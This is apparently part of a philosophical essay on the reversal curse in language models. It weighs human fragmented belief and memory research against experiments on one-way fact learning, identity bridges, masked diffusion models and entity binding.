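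Connections that no one asks about are a bigger problem for this view. Suppose one document gives Mara Ellison's birth year as 1990 and another dates *The Salt Road* to 1994. Someone who knew the subject well would probably notice that Ellison cannot have directed the film at age four. A model that connects facts only in its context could repeat both dates in separate conversations until a question brought them together.

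## The case that human knowledge is fragmented too

People also hold related beliefs for years without connecting them. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees apart, so the three could not all be true.

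Cases like this suggest a defence of language models. People understand many subjects even though their knowledge is fragmented, so fragmentation alone doesn't rule out understanding. But this defence works only if people's failures resemble the models' failures in both kind and degree.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

Lewis explained his mistake by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained the belief about the street's direction, another the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. If $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are a person's fragments, his rule for what that person believes is

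$$B(p) \iff F_i \text{ implies } p \text{ for at least one } i$$

On this rule, someone believes whatever follows from any one of their beliefs. But they can believe $p$ and believe $q$ without believing "$p$ and $q$", because the two may never occur in the same fragment. Lewis therefore never believed the impossible combination of all three claims. When the fragments came together, he immediately changed his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

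Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues against the simpler view that Lewis had a single inconsistent set of beliefs, because people in this position don't act as if the town were impossible. They don't choose directions at random or start reading about exotic geometry. In Egan's version of the case, Lewis confidently points one way for north when he is on Nassau Street and another way when he is on the train, and each answer fits a possible town. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas from which a person picks a map. A full description of someone's beliefs must also include when they use each map, because someone who used Lewis's two maps the other way round would have the same atlas but would point in different directions.

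Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea in the same period, gave the example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player. As Egan retells it, the player makes excellent moves but gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Two fragments guide him at the same time, one when he moves pieces and the other when he talks about them.

### Information available for one purpose and not another

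*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives an example that is much closer to the reversal curse than contradictions are. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans and says he knows, but he can't produce the name. Elga and Rayo compare his memory to a telephone book sorted by name. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" telephone books, which contained exactly the same listings sorted by number.

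Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an *access table*, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. A model trained on "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*" has a similar table:

| What the question supplies | Jack's answer | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | Apartment 23-H | *The Salt Road* |
| The apartment or the film | None | Usually wrong |

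If Jack knows who lives in 23-H, it seems arbitrary to say that the model knows nothing about who directed the film. But Jack is invented, so his case is evidence about how we would describe someone with such a memory, not about how often human memory works this way. Jack can also tell that the name is somewhere in his memory, while a model that names the wrong director may give no sign that it has the right name stored.

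People often recognise an answer they can't recall. Egan's example is Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. The same test would be misleading for a model, because the question "Did Mara Ellison direct *The Salt Road*?" contains her name. The model could answer by going from the name to the film, as it did in training, so a correct "yes" would not show that the model had any link from the film to her.

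Another of Egan's examples is about using knowledge rather than recalling it. During a thunderstorm, the power fails and a man's television goes dark. He decides to go upstairs and check his email on the computer, which doesn't work either. He knows how computers get their power and would have said so if asked, but he didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do. Models that answer two questions correctly but fail to combine the answers may have a similar problem.

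An access table describes what a person or system can do with information, not how it does so. Elga and Rayo use an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. By this standard, a model that works out a fact when asked has as much access to it as one that stored it, provided the fact is immediately available, which is how Elga and Rayo define "accessible". A model that can name the director of *The Salt Road* only after listing dozens of candidates therefore lacks access to the answer, even if its weights contain everything it needs.

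### Crediting fragmented people with belief

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that a theory of rationality has to allow for people failing to connect things they know. He accepts that beliefs form a web, as Quine said, but thinks the web is "quilted" into fairly independent patches. For example, at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory.

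His other main example is a man called Smith, who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith has lit plenty of bonfires, so he knows that flames ignite petrol, and he wouldn't touch the tip of the match. It is more plausible that Smith had a stable belief that flames ignite petrol and failed to retrieve it, because he was thinking of the match as a source of light, than that he didn't believe it at that moment. Cherniak argues that if we said he didn't believe it, we would also have to say that people change their minds back and forth every time they forget something and remember it again.

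Cherniak bases this explanation on a standard picture of memory. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, usually estimated at about six unrelated words, and their other beliefs stay in long-term memory. Those beliefs have practically no influence on one another or on action until the person retrieves them. This resembles the division between a model's context and its weights, except that a model's context may hold whole books. People also remember some of what they work out, while a model normally doesn't store in its weights what it works out in its context.

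Some fragmentation is also unavoidable for anyone with limited time. Making sure that a new belief is consistent with everything else would mean checking it against every combination of existing beliefs, of which there are

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

for someone with only 100 beliefs. People therefore have to search a small part of their memory, and they do better than chance because they group beliefs by subject. The cost is that they miss a relevant belief when they have filed it under another subject, as Smith did. A standard of perfect consistency would imply that nobody believes anything, so Cherniak proposes *minimal rationality*. A person must make some of the useful inferences from their beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all.

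Elga and Rayo are more careful about when to ascribe belief. They reject the rule that someone believes whatever is available to them in at least one situation, although Stalnaker relied on something similar. They consider a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. Neither "she believes he had a beard" nor "she believes he had no beard" would predict both behaviors. For ordinary belief, they suggest asking whether the person has enough of the dispositions we associate with the belief. By this test, Jack probably believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, since he could also deliver a letter addressed to her. The case for ascribing belief is much weaker for a model that can only use a fact to complete the sentence it was trained on.

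### The holist's reply

Holists can accept that human belief is fragmented. Norby's *Against fragmentation* lists the holist Donald Davidson among the philosophers who divide the mind into compartments. Davidson thinks that having one belief requires having others, and a large enough compartment can supply them.

Cherniak also limits how fragmented beliefs can be. No one could have "2 + 2 = 4" as their only belief, because having any beliefs requires a "critical mass" of them. A creature that retrieved its supposed beliefs at random would not have beliefs either, because its actions would bear no sensible relation to them. He also holds people to a higher standard for beliefs they are currently thinking about. A man who proved $a = b$ and $b = c$ at different points in a long derivation may later wonder whether $a = c$. If he were thinking about both results and still couldn't see that $a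 = c$, we would doubt he had understood the question. Models often meet this higher standard, since many of the failures in earlier experiments disappeared when the facts were in the context.

The human examples are a better defense of some kinds of fragmented knowledge than of others. Each of Lewis's fragments was a map of a town that he could use to find routes and work out directions. A model whose knowledge of film history was divided into a few well-connected parts would be no worse off than Lewis. A model that stored each sentence separately would be more like the person in Kelp's litmus example, whom Kelp credits with little or no understanding even though the person is human.

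People are also supposed to repair their fragmentation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop a theory in which rational people don't have to know every logical truth, but do often have to engage in trains of thought that make their minds more unified. A holist can therefore say that Lewis understood the geography of Princeton better after he noticed the conflict. The examples show that understanding doesn't require perfect integration, but integration may still improve it.

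Norby doubts that fragments explain anything. Memories that belong to the same system can have different triggers. Someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing "Sal", and a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but none about spiders. If two beliefs belong to different fragments whenever a person uses them on different occasions, then "he didn't use the belief because its fragment was inactive" means only that he didn't use it. Norby also points out that we often act on things we don't believe. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you may go along with "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation moving, though you know that the tooth isn't gold. A theory that counts any claim a person sometimes acts on as a belief doesn't separate beliefs from claims the person merely goes along with.

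Egan, like Elga and Rayo, sees the danger of triviality and wants the situations in an access table to be broad enough to reveal a pattern. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it may be impossible to describe limited access systematically without details of how the mind stores information. For language models, the direction of the question is a condition broad enough to reveal a pattern. A researcher who knows the order in which a set of new facts appeared in fine-tuning can predict which questions the model will fail before asking any of them. Norby's objection applies when someone claims that a model "has the fact in another fragment" only after it fails.

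### Backward lists and reversed pairs

Almost everyone recites the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues point to a large psychological literature showing that people find it harder to recall lists in reverse, and ask whether this is the human counterpart of the reversal curse. They cite Li and Lewandowsky (1995), who found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and took this as a sign that the two directions depend on different mechanisms.

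However, the difficulty of reciting a list backwards mostly has only a superficial resemblance to the reversal curse. The person has to keep track of a whole sequence and produce every item in an unpractised order, whereas someone naming the director of *The Salt Road* has only one link to reverse. A person who slowly recites the alphabet backwards can also get from each letter to the one before it, if only by running through part of the alphabet in the usual order.

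Learned word pairs are a better comparison. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as "table–river", and the experimenter later gives them either word and asks for the other. Asch and Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that an association between two items is equally strong in both directions. They attributed apparent exceptions to differences in how easily people could bring each item to mind. If people have only practised producing the second word of each pair, that word will be easier to produce even if the association is equally strong in both directions.

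Someone who recalls pairs equally well in both directions could have a single link for each pair or two separate links of similar strength. Suppose people recall 60% of pairs in each direction. If the two directions were independent, they would recall about 36% of the pairs both ways ($0.6 \times 0.6$) and 48% in only one direction. If a single link served both directions, they would recall close to 60% both ways and almost none in only one. Kahana (2002) looked at individual pairs and found that success in one direction strongly predicted success in the other. This could mean that each pair has a single link, but it could also mean that some pairs are more memorable, which would strengthen two separate links together. In either case, the result shows that people who learn a pair in one order can normally use it in the other.

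The models in Berglund and colleagues' experiment failed to recall facts in the reverse of the order they were trained on. When the training facts gave the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. When the facts gave the name first, and the model was prompted with the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. A person who fails to recall a name may still find it familiar or relearn it quickly, but these probabilities gave no sign of even a weak link from description to name. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no ordering effect in humans as stark as this.

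The gap may be partly due to differences in how people and models learn. People studying word pairs often expect a test, and they usually see both words at once and can rehearse them in either order, while next-token prediction rewards only one order. A sentence that someone reads once in a film review may leave a more one-sided memory, as Jack's case suggests. Berglund and colleagues mostly left the question of whether people have a reversal curse to future work, and the human evidence they cite comes from other studies that used different materials.

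A fair comparison would teach people and models the same invented facts, in one order only. It would match the two groups on accuracy in the trained direction before reversing any questions, because a person who had forgotten most of the facts would fail in both directions. It would also need to record partial success, such as choosing the right name from a list, and prevent people from rehearsing the facts in reverse. If people still did almost as well in the untrained direction, the difference between them and the models would be hard to attribute to the materials.

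### Monkeys and learned signs

Other primates may resemble the models more closely than humans do. According to Berglund and colleagues, research on primates indicates that they often fail to reverse what they learned in one order. In *Brain mechanisms of reversible symbolic reference* (2023), van Kerkoerle and colleagues taught humans and monkeys pairs of stimuli in a fixed order, so that one came to signal the other. They then used brain imaging to test whether mismatched pairs produced a surprise response. Humans showed this response whether the stimuli appeared in the learned order or in reverse, but monkeys showed it only in the learned order.

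This method has an advantage over asking questions, because the monkeys didn't have to understand a task or produce an answer. But it measures whether the brain registers a violation, not whether the monkey can supply the missing item. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues propose that reversible links are important for symbols, since a person who learns a word for a thing can recall either one from the other.

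This result both supports and weakens the fourth view. It shows that a brain can learn an association in one direction only, so one-way links are not peculiar to language models or to next-token prediction. But the view depends on a likeness between models and people, and people were the exception here. Monkeys and models may also fail for different reasons, since GPT-4 can reverse a fact that it has in its context.

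### Experts who disagree with themselves

Psychologists have observed something similar to Lewis's two maps in experiments, and they call it *knowledge partitioning*. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced Australian bushfire commanders to predict how fires would spread when wind and slope pushed them in different directions. Some descriptions presented the fire as one that crews had to bring under control, and others as a back burn, which crews light deliberately to remove fuel from the path of a larger fire. The commanders' predictions depended on the description, even when the fires were physically identical.

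These were experts in their own field, and the description made no difference to the physics. They seem to have learned separate rules of thumb for two kinds of job. Similarly, a language model can show knowledge when a question is presented one way but not another, as with the small models that answered questions about invented people but couldn't complete those people's biographies.

Still, each of the commanders' fragments was a working method that accounted for wind or slope and applied to new fires, whereas Howe and Wingate's models had trouble using the same fact in a second format. The commanders' inconsistency therefore supports Lewis's picture of a few rich fragments better than it supports the comparison with isolated facts.

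Surroundings can also affect what people remember. In a famous experiment, Godden and Baddeley (1975) had divers learn lists of words either on land or under water, and the divers recalled more words when tested in the same environment. Murre (2021) repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect. But Smith and Vela (2001) reviewed many experiments on surroundings and memory and found a reliable though modest effect on average, which was weaker when people had other cues to rely on.

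This record makes context-dependent memory a poor excuse for large failures in models. A change of room may make a person forget some words from an arbitrary list, but not normally their mother's name. There is better support for the lesson Norby draws from research on retrieval, that the right cue can bring back a memory that seemed lost. Similarly, a list of the other kings of Nepal can help models recall the tenth. We can infer little from this similarity in recall about whether the recalled facts inform one another.

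### Solutions that need a hint

Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied a failure much like Smith's with the match. They used Karl Duncker's problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the problem, some people read a story about a general who couldn't send his whole army down any one road to a fortress, so he divided it into small groups that converged from all sides.

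Most people who had read the story solved the problem once the experimenter hinted that the story might help. Far fewer solved it without the hint, although they had read the story shortly before. They remembered the story and could apply it, so the missing step was noticing that it was relevant. Cherniak cites Duncker's problem-solving experiments as another example of Smith's lapse.

A model that answers correctly once researchers put the relevant document in its context resembles a person who solves a problem after a hint. So needing help to find the relevant knowledge doesn't distinguish models from people. If needing a hint meant that a system lacked understanding, the same would be true of most of Gick and Holyoak's participants.

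But the participants had a harder search than the model does. A military story and a medical problem have no characters, objects or setting in common, so the solver has to notice that they share a structure, whereas the two facts needed to say where a film's director was born both name the director. People's trouble with distant analogies is therefore weak evidence that they share a model's failure to join two facts about Mara Ellison. Egan's power cut is a closer parallel, because the missing fact was obvious, but that was a momentary slip that the person would have caught if asked.

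### Corrections that people remember but don't apply

People also fail to adjust their conclusions after a correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that volatile materials had been stored carelessly in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still relied on the materials to answer questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the smoke, even though they could report the correction when asked about it directly.

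On the surface, this is a failed ripple effect. The readers accepted a change to one fact but kept the conclusions that depended on it, as an edited model may do. Updated models that accept both an old answer and a new one look similar. If people can understand something despite such lapses, a few outdated answers after an edit can't show that a model lacks understanding.

The two errors may have different causes, though. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the materials less when the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson. Without one, readers had no cause for the fire and seem to have fallen back on the original one. That detail was hard to remove because they had connected it to the smoke and the rest of the story. An edited model that gives the old director's birthplace may instead never have linked the two facts.

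## Whether failure on reversed questions shows a missing connection

A model can fail a reversed question for reasons other than a missing connection between the two directions of a fact, and it can also answer correctly without that connection. Failure appears to show fragmented knowledge at the most basic level because reversing a fact seems to require only the fact itself, while combining two facts, or revising one after a correction, requires a link between separate facts.

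### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues ran their most controlled test on invented facts. GPT-4 wrote pairs of names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne and the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and the researchers divided them at random into three groups of 30. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. Facts in the last group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts hold in both directions. With 30 wordings per order, this made 3,600 short documents. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on them, the researchers tested it with ten new prompts per fact. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored:

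| Order in training | Trained direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

In each of 12 fine-tuning runs, three for each of four model sizes, the probability of the right name given a description did not differ statistically significantly from that of a random name. In 11 of the runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable.

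"The Reversal Curse" reports several attempts to make the reversal work. The researchers varied the training settings, tried Llama models, and trained the smallest GPT-3 on a larger set with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each. That model scored 99.9% when it had to give the name in the trained direction and 0.0% on reversals. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed over 80% of the instructions that mentioned the question first, but under 7% of those that mentioned the answer first, a rate the researchers attributed to chance.

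When each fact was given in the context with three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, reversed at least 96.7% of the facts, and the larger versions reversed all of them. The models could therefore reverse a statement in the context but not a fact they had learned in fine-tuning.

### Tom Cruise's mother

In the better-known test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it each of these parents' names and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They asked each question ten times and counted it as a success if any answer was correct, partly because the model might name a sibling of the celebrity.

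This result is only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's training data. They suspect that the data rarely mentioned the parent before the celebrity. They also note that slightly different prompts might have raised GPT-4's score.

The choice of pairs also exaggerates the gap. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score in that direction was 100% by construction. If a school picked the pupils who did best on one exam and gave them another, their average would probably fall even if the exams were equally hard. The researchers tested Llama models on the same pairs as a check, so those results may share some of this bias.

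The two questions also start from different people, and Tom Cruise is mentioned in many more texts than Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Fame affects recall even when the direction stays the same. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, without written reasoning, could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. They compared different facts rather than the same fact asked about from each end, but their result shows that a gap of 21 points can arise for reasons unrelated to reversal.

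### Why the candidate answers tie

Next-token prediction gives a model no direct reason to learn the link from B to A, but the link could still form as a side effect of learning other things. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out when this happens in a transformer with one layer. Their model reads a question as a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives both equal attention. Its score for a candidate answer $y$ is

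$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{y,\text{name}} + W_{y,\text{relation}}\right)$$

where $W$ is a table of learned numbers.

Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and the model trains only on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". For Alice and Bob, the part of the table that links names to names looks like this, with invented numbers:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

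The columns stand for the name in the question and the rows for the name in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second in both. The 1 is the link from Alice to Bob that training created, and $x$ is the link from Bob to Alice.

No training sentence determines $x$. But according to an earlier result that Ma and colleagues rely on, training tends towards the table with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those that fit the data. The nuclear norm measures the size of a table in a way that favours tables whose rows resemble one another. For two rows and two columns it is

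$$\|M\|_* = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2 + 2\,|\det M|}$$

Here this equals $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. At that value, the model has no link from Bob to Alice. When it is asked for Bob's wife, the word "wife" narrows the answer to Alice or Carol, but the model gives both the same score.

Now add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which Ma and colleagues call an *identity bridge*. These say nothing about who is married to whom, but they force the model to link each name to itself:

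$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & x \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For values of $x$ up to 4, the nuclear norm is now $\sqrt{x^2 - 2x + 17}$. It is about 4.12 at $x = 0$ and has its minimum of 4 at $x = 1$. The most compact table therefore includes a link from Bob to Alice, although no training sentence stated it.

To get the scores for "Who is Bob's wife?", suppose that "husband" adds 1 to the men's names and subtracts 1 from the women's, and that "wife" does the opposite. Before halving, the totals are:

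| Candidate | Marriages only | Marriages and identity sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Carol | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Bob | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Dan | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The identity sentences break the tie in favour of Alice. I treated each couple separately in my calculations, but Ma and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the tie arises and the identity sentences break it whenever there are two or more couples.

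The proof assumes that inverse relations point in opposite directions. The researchers set the list of numbers for "wife" to the exact negative of the list for "husband", and the list for "name" to zero. They defend this by citing the regularities in word representations that put "king" minus "man" plus "woman" close to "queen". The inverse relation between "husband" and "wife" is thus built into the model, which has to learn only who is married to whom. Without this assumption, the link from Bob to Alice might not be enough to produce the right answer. In the example above, if "wife" added nothing to any score, the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

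### Half the reversals in a real model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 100 couples made by pairing names at random. When they trained it only on sentences giving each wife's husband, it answered none of the reversed questions correctly. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, despite the proof. By the end of training, the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

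A more elaborate sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", worked. The researchers combined it with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and accuracy on reversed questions rose to about 50%, both for couples and for parents and children. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but fell to 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay.

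No training sentence required the model to produce Alice's name when given Bob's, so the 50% is good evidence that a model's weights can acquire a link that training didn't teach directly. It is less clear that the model reversed a single fact. It learns from "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" who the wife of Alice's husband is, and from another sentence that Alice's husband is Bob. It then has to apply what it learned about "Alice's husband" to "Bob", which is closer to combining two facts than to reversing one. Ma and colleagues show that, in their theory, the task is equivalent to learning that one person who lives in Japan speaks Japanese and concluding that another resident does too.

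Ordinary text rarely contains sentences like these, so the result doesn't suggest that existing models have links in both directions. But it does show that predicting the next token doesn't always produce one-way links.

### Training a model to fill in the name

A more direct remedy is to train the model to predict the earlier entity from the later one. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, using the invented celebrities and GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. They fine-tuned the version with 2 billion weights on sentences that gave the name first, then tested whether it could name the person from the description. It was right 88% of the time after learning by filling in blanks and 0% after learning by next-token prediction. The facts and the model were the same, so the training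 task must have made the difference.

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied which part of such training matters. They tested Gemma-3 4B, which read a sentence with some words hidden and then had to write it out in full, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions and fills in the hidden words. BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, and Gemma answered 45.0%. Both dropped to 0% when the training never hid the entity that the question asks for.

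In a simpler artificial dataset, they also varied which parts of each fact they hid. For the model that wrote sentences out in full, hiding the missing entity was nearly enough. For the BERT-style model, only hiding both entities worked reliably.

The identity-bridge experiment suggests that a model can answer a reversed question without having practised predicting A from B, because the Llama model had to predict Alice's name but never from Bob's. Practice at predicting the missing entity may still be necessary.

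### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model that generates text by filling in blanks in any order, do much better than ordinary models on reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with three ordinary models after fine-tuning all five on facts in one order. One set of facts named parents before their children, and another, T-REx, linked entities to descriptions.

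| Model | Generates text by | Parent–child, reversed | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | filling in blanks | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | filling in blanks | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | predicting the next token | 15.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | predicting the next token | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | predicting the next token | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

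Dream began as a next-token model before its developers converted it, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA on T-REx.

Practice at filling in blanks doesn't fully explain this. If a model learns to complete "____ is B" with A, it has learned to find A when B comes after the blank. In the reversed statement, "B is ____", B comes before it. The study explains how the learning carries over with a one-layer model, in which a visible word B at position $j$ adds this amount to the score of A in a blank at position $i$:

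$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports A as an answer, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how strongly the blank attends to B. In most modern models, word order affects $\alpha$ but not $Y$. Training on "____ is B" with A as the answer increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same value when B comes before the blank, as long as the blank still attends to B.

To check this, the researchers trained one-layer models that differed only in how they represented word positions. The model that mixed position into $Y$ answered 11.5% of reversed questions correctly on sequences ten tokens long. The model with RoPE, which many current models use, answered 43.1% correctly, and the model with ALiBi, which disturbs attention least, answered 99.8%. A one-layer next-token model answered none correctly.

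This theory explains success on reversed questions by two separate links, one for each direction. $Y_{A,B}$ helps the model find A when it sees B, and $Y_{B,A}$ helps it find B when it sees A. Next-token training on "A is B" increases only $Y_{B,A}$. Fill-in-the-blank training that hides each entity in turn increases both, which is how it overcomes the reversal curse, at least in the one-layer model.

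### One record or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that larger models also store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, because a fact and its reverse had very different hidden states and a linear probe could not identify the change from one to the other. In Gemma, this change resembled switching to an unrelated fact, while in BERT-Large it mostly resembled switching to another fact about the same entity. BERT-Large therefore seems to group its entries by entity more than Gemma does.

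The probe tests only for linear structure, and I think the distances between hidden states are weak evidence too, because the researchers recorded those states at the position where the model answers. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its hidden states should differ even if both answers come from the same record.

The drop to 0% when training never hid the missing entity is stronger evidence, because a model with a single record of the fact would probably have answered at least some of the reversed questions. The model might still have had a single record that it couldn't retrieve from the other entity. The failure would then be one of recall, with the connection missing between the question and the fact. In practice, though, a record that a model can retrieve from only one entity is hard to distinguish from a one-way link.

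### Names and the things they name

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) suggests that models fail on reversed questions because of how they represent entities. A model builds a representation of Mara Ellison in its early layers when it reads her name, and another in its late layers when it predicts her name. If the model doesn't treat these as the same person, what it learns about her as a subject won't be available when she is the answer. Cognitive scientists call the task of joining such scattered information the *binding problem*.

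Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers on artificial facts in which each entity was a single symbol with its own list of numbers. The models saw both directions of every fact about one group of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another group. Wang and Sun then tested the models on the missing directions and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the depth of the model and the number of entities. Next-token models can therefore learn to reverse facts in principle.

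When they gave each entity a two-token name instead, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They attribute this partly to names sharing tokens. If ten people are called Mara, an update about one of them also changes the model's representation of the others. This may also be why Ma and colleagues' model did much better with single-token numbers than with long names.

Wang and Sun then redesigned the model to predict an internal representation of the next entity instead of its name, so that it represented an entity the same way whether the entity was the subject or the answer. This version could reverse facts, though it did worse with more layers and when more entities shared a token. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities apart improved its performance. An ordinary model with the same memory layer still failed, so inconsistent representations seem to be the main obstacle and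 shared tokens a secondary one.

The redesigned model could also use reversal to derive new facts. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it could learn during training that Z equals 8 and then use Z in further sums. On problems with hundreds or thousands of such facts, it was more accurate than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their context. This is closer to integrated knowledge than a second memorised entry would be, because learning one fact changes what the model can answer about others.

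Wang and Sun caution that their solution relies heavily on what they already knew about the task. They had to know where in the model the entities would be represented, and they designed the memory layer on the assumption that each name belongs to exactly one thing. The success with single symbols may not generalize, since the small models that Lampinen and colleagues trained on invented entities scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. The two studies differ in data and training, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

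### Questions that are not true reversals

Some reversed questions ask for more than the original fact contains. Suppose a model learns that Mara Ellison was born in Tromsø. It shouldn't name her whenever someone asks for a person born there, because many other people were. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\, p(A)}{p(B)}$$

If A is Mara Ellison and B is being born in Tromsø, then $p(B \mid A)$ is 1. But if the model knows of 500 people born in Tromsø, all equally likely to come up, $p(A \mid B)$ is 1 in 500. If B is instead directing *The Salt Road*, both probabilities are close to 1 because the film has one director. A model that strengthened both directions equally after every sentence would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* calls this "over-reversal" and warns that swapping A and B doesn't always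 produce a valid question.

This objection is partly valid for the test with real parents, who may have several children or share their names with other people. It doesn't explain the results for invented celebrities, because Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit exactly one person. Their probability test also partly avoids the problem. Even if a description fitted 500 people, learning that it fits Uriah Hawthorne should make his name somewhat more probable than a random one, but it didn't.

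### Reversed questions in recent models

Calderon and colleagues tested reversal in 13 models in February 2026, using facts from Wikipedia and discarding questions that had more than one answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when asked in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse.

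A gap of nine points is far smaller than the collapse in the fine-tuning experiments, but it doesn't mean that newer models have learned to reverse facts. Calderon and colleagues took the order of each fact from one Wikipedia article, and the models had probably read many of the same facts elsewhere in the opposite order. When researchers controlled the order, a recent model, Qwen-3.5-4B, still went from 100% to 0% on the T-REx facts.

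Calderon and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a failure of recall. When they turned the questions into multiple choice, the gap disappeared. Reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that if the models had no link from B to A, reversed questions should have been harder in this format too.

I don't think this follows. A multiple-choice question includes Mara Ellison's name, just as a yes-or-no question that names her does, so a model could check each option using only the link from name to film. The result shows that the models had stored the fact in some form, which Calderon and colleagues had already established by other means. It doesn't show that the models had linked the name and the film in both directions.

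### Tests that would settle it

A useful experiment would be to give multiple-choice questions to a model fine-tuned on facts stated in only one direction. If the model chose the right name from a list, even though the description alone made that name no more probable than a random one, multiple-choice questions couldn't show whether the reverse link exists. If the model did no better than chance, Calderon and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

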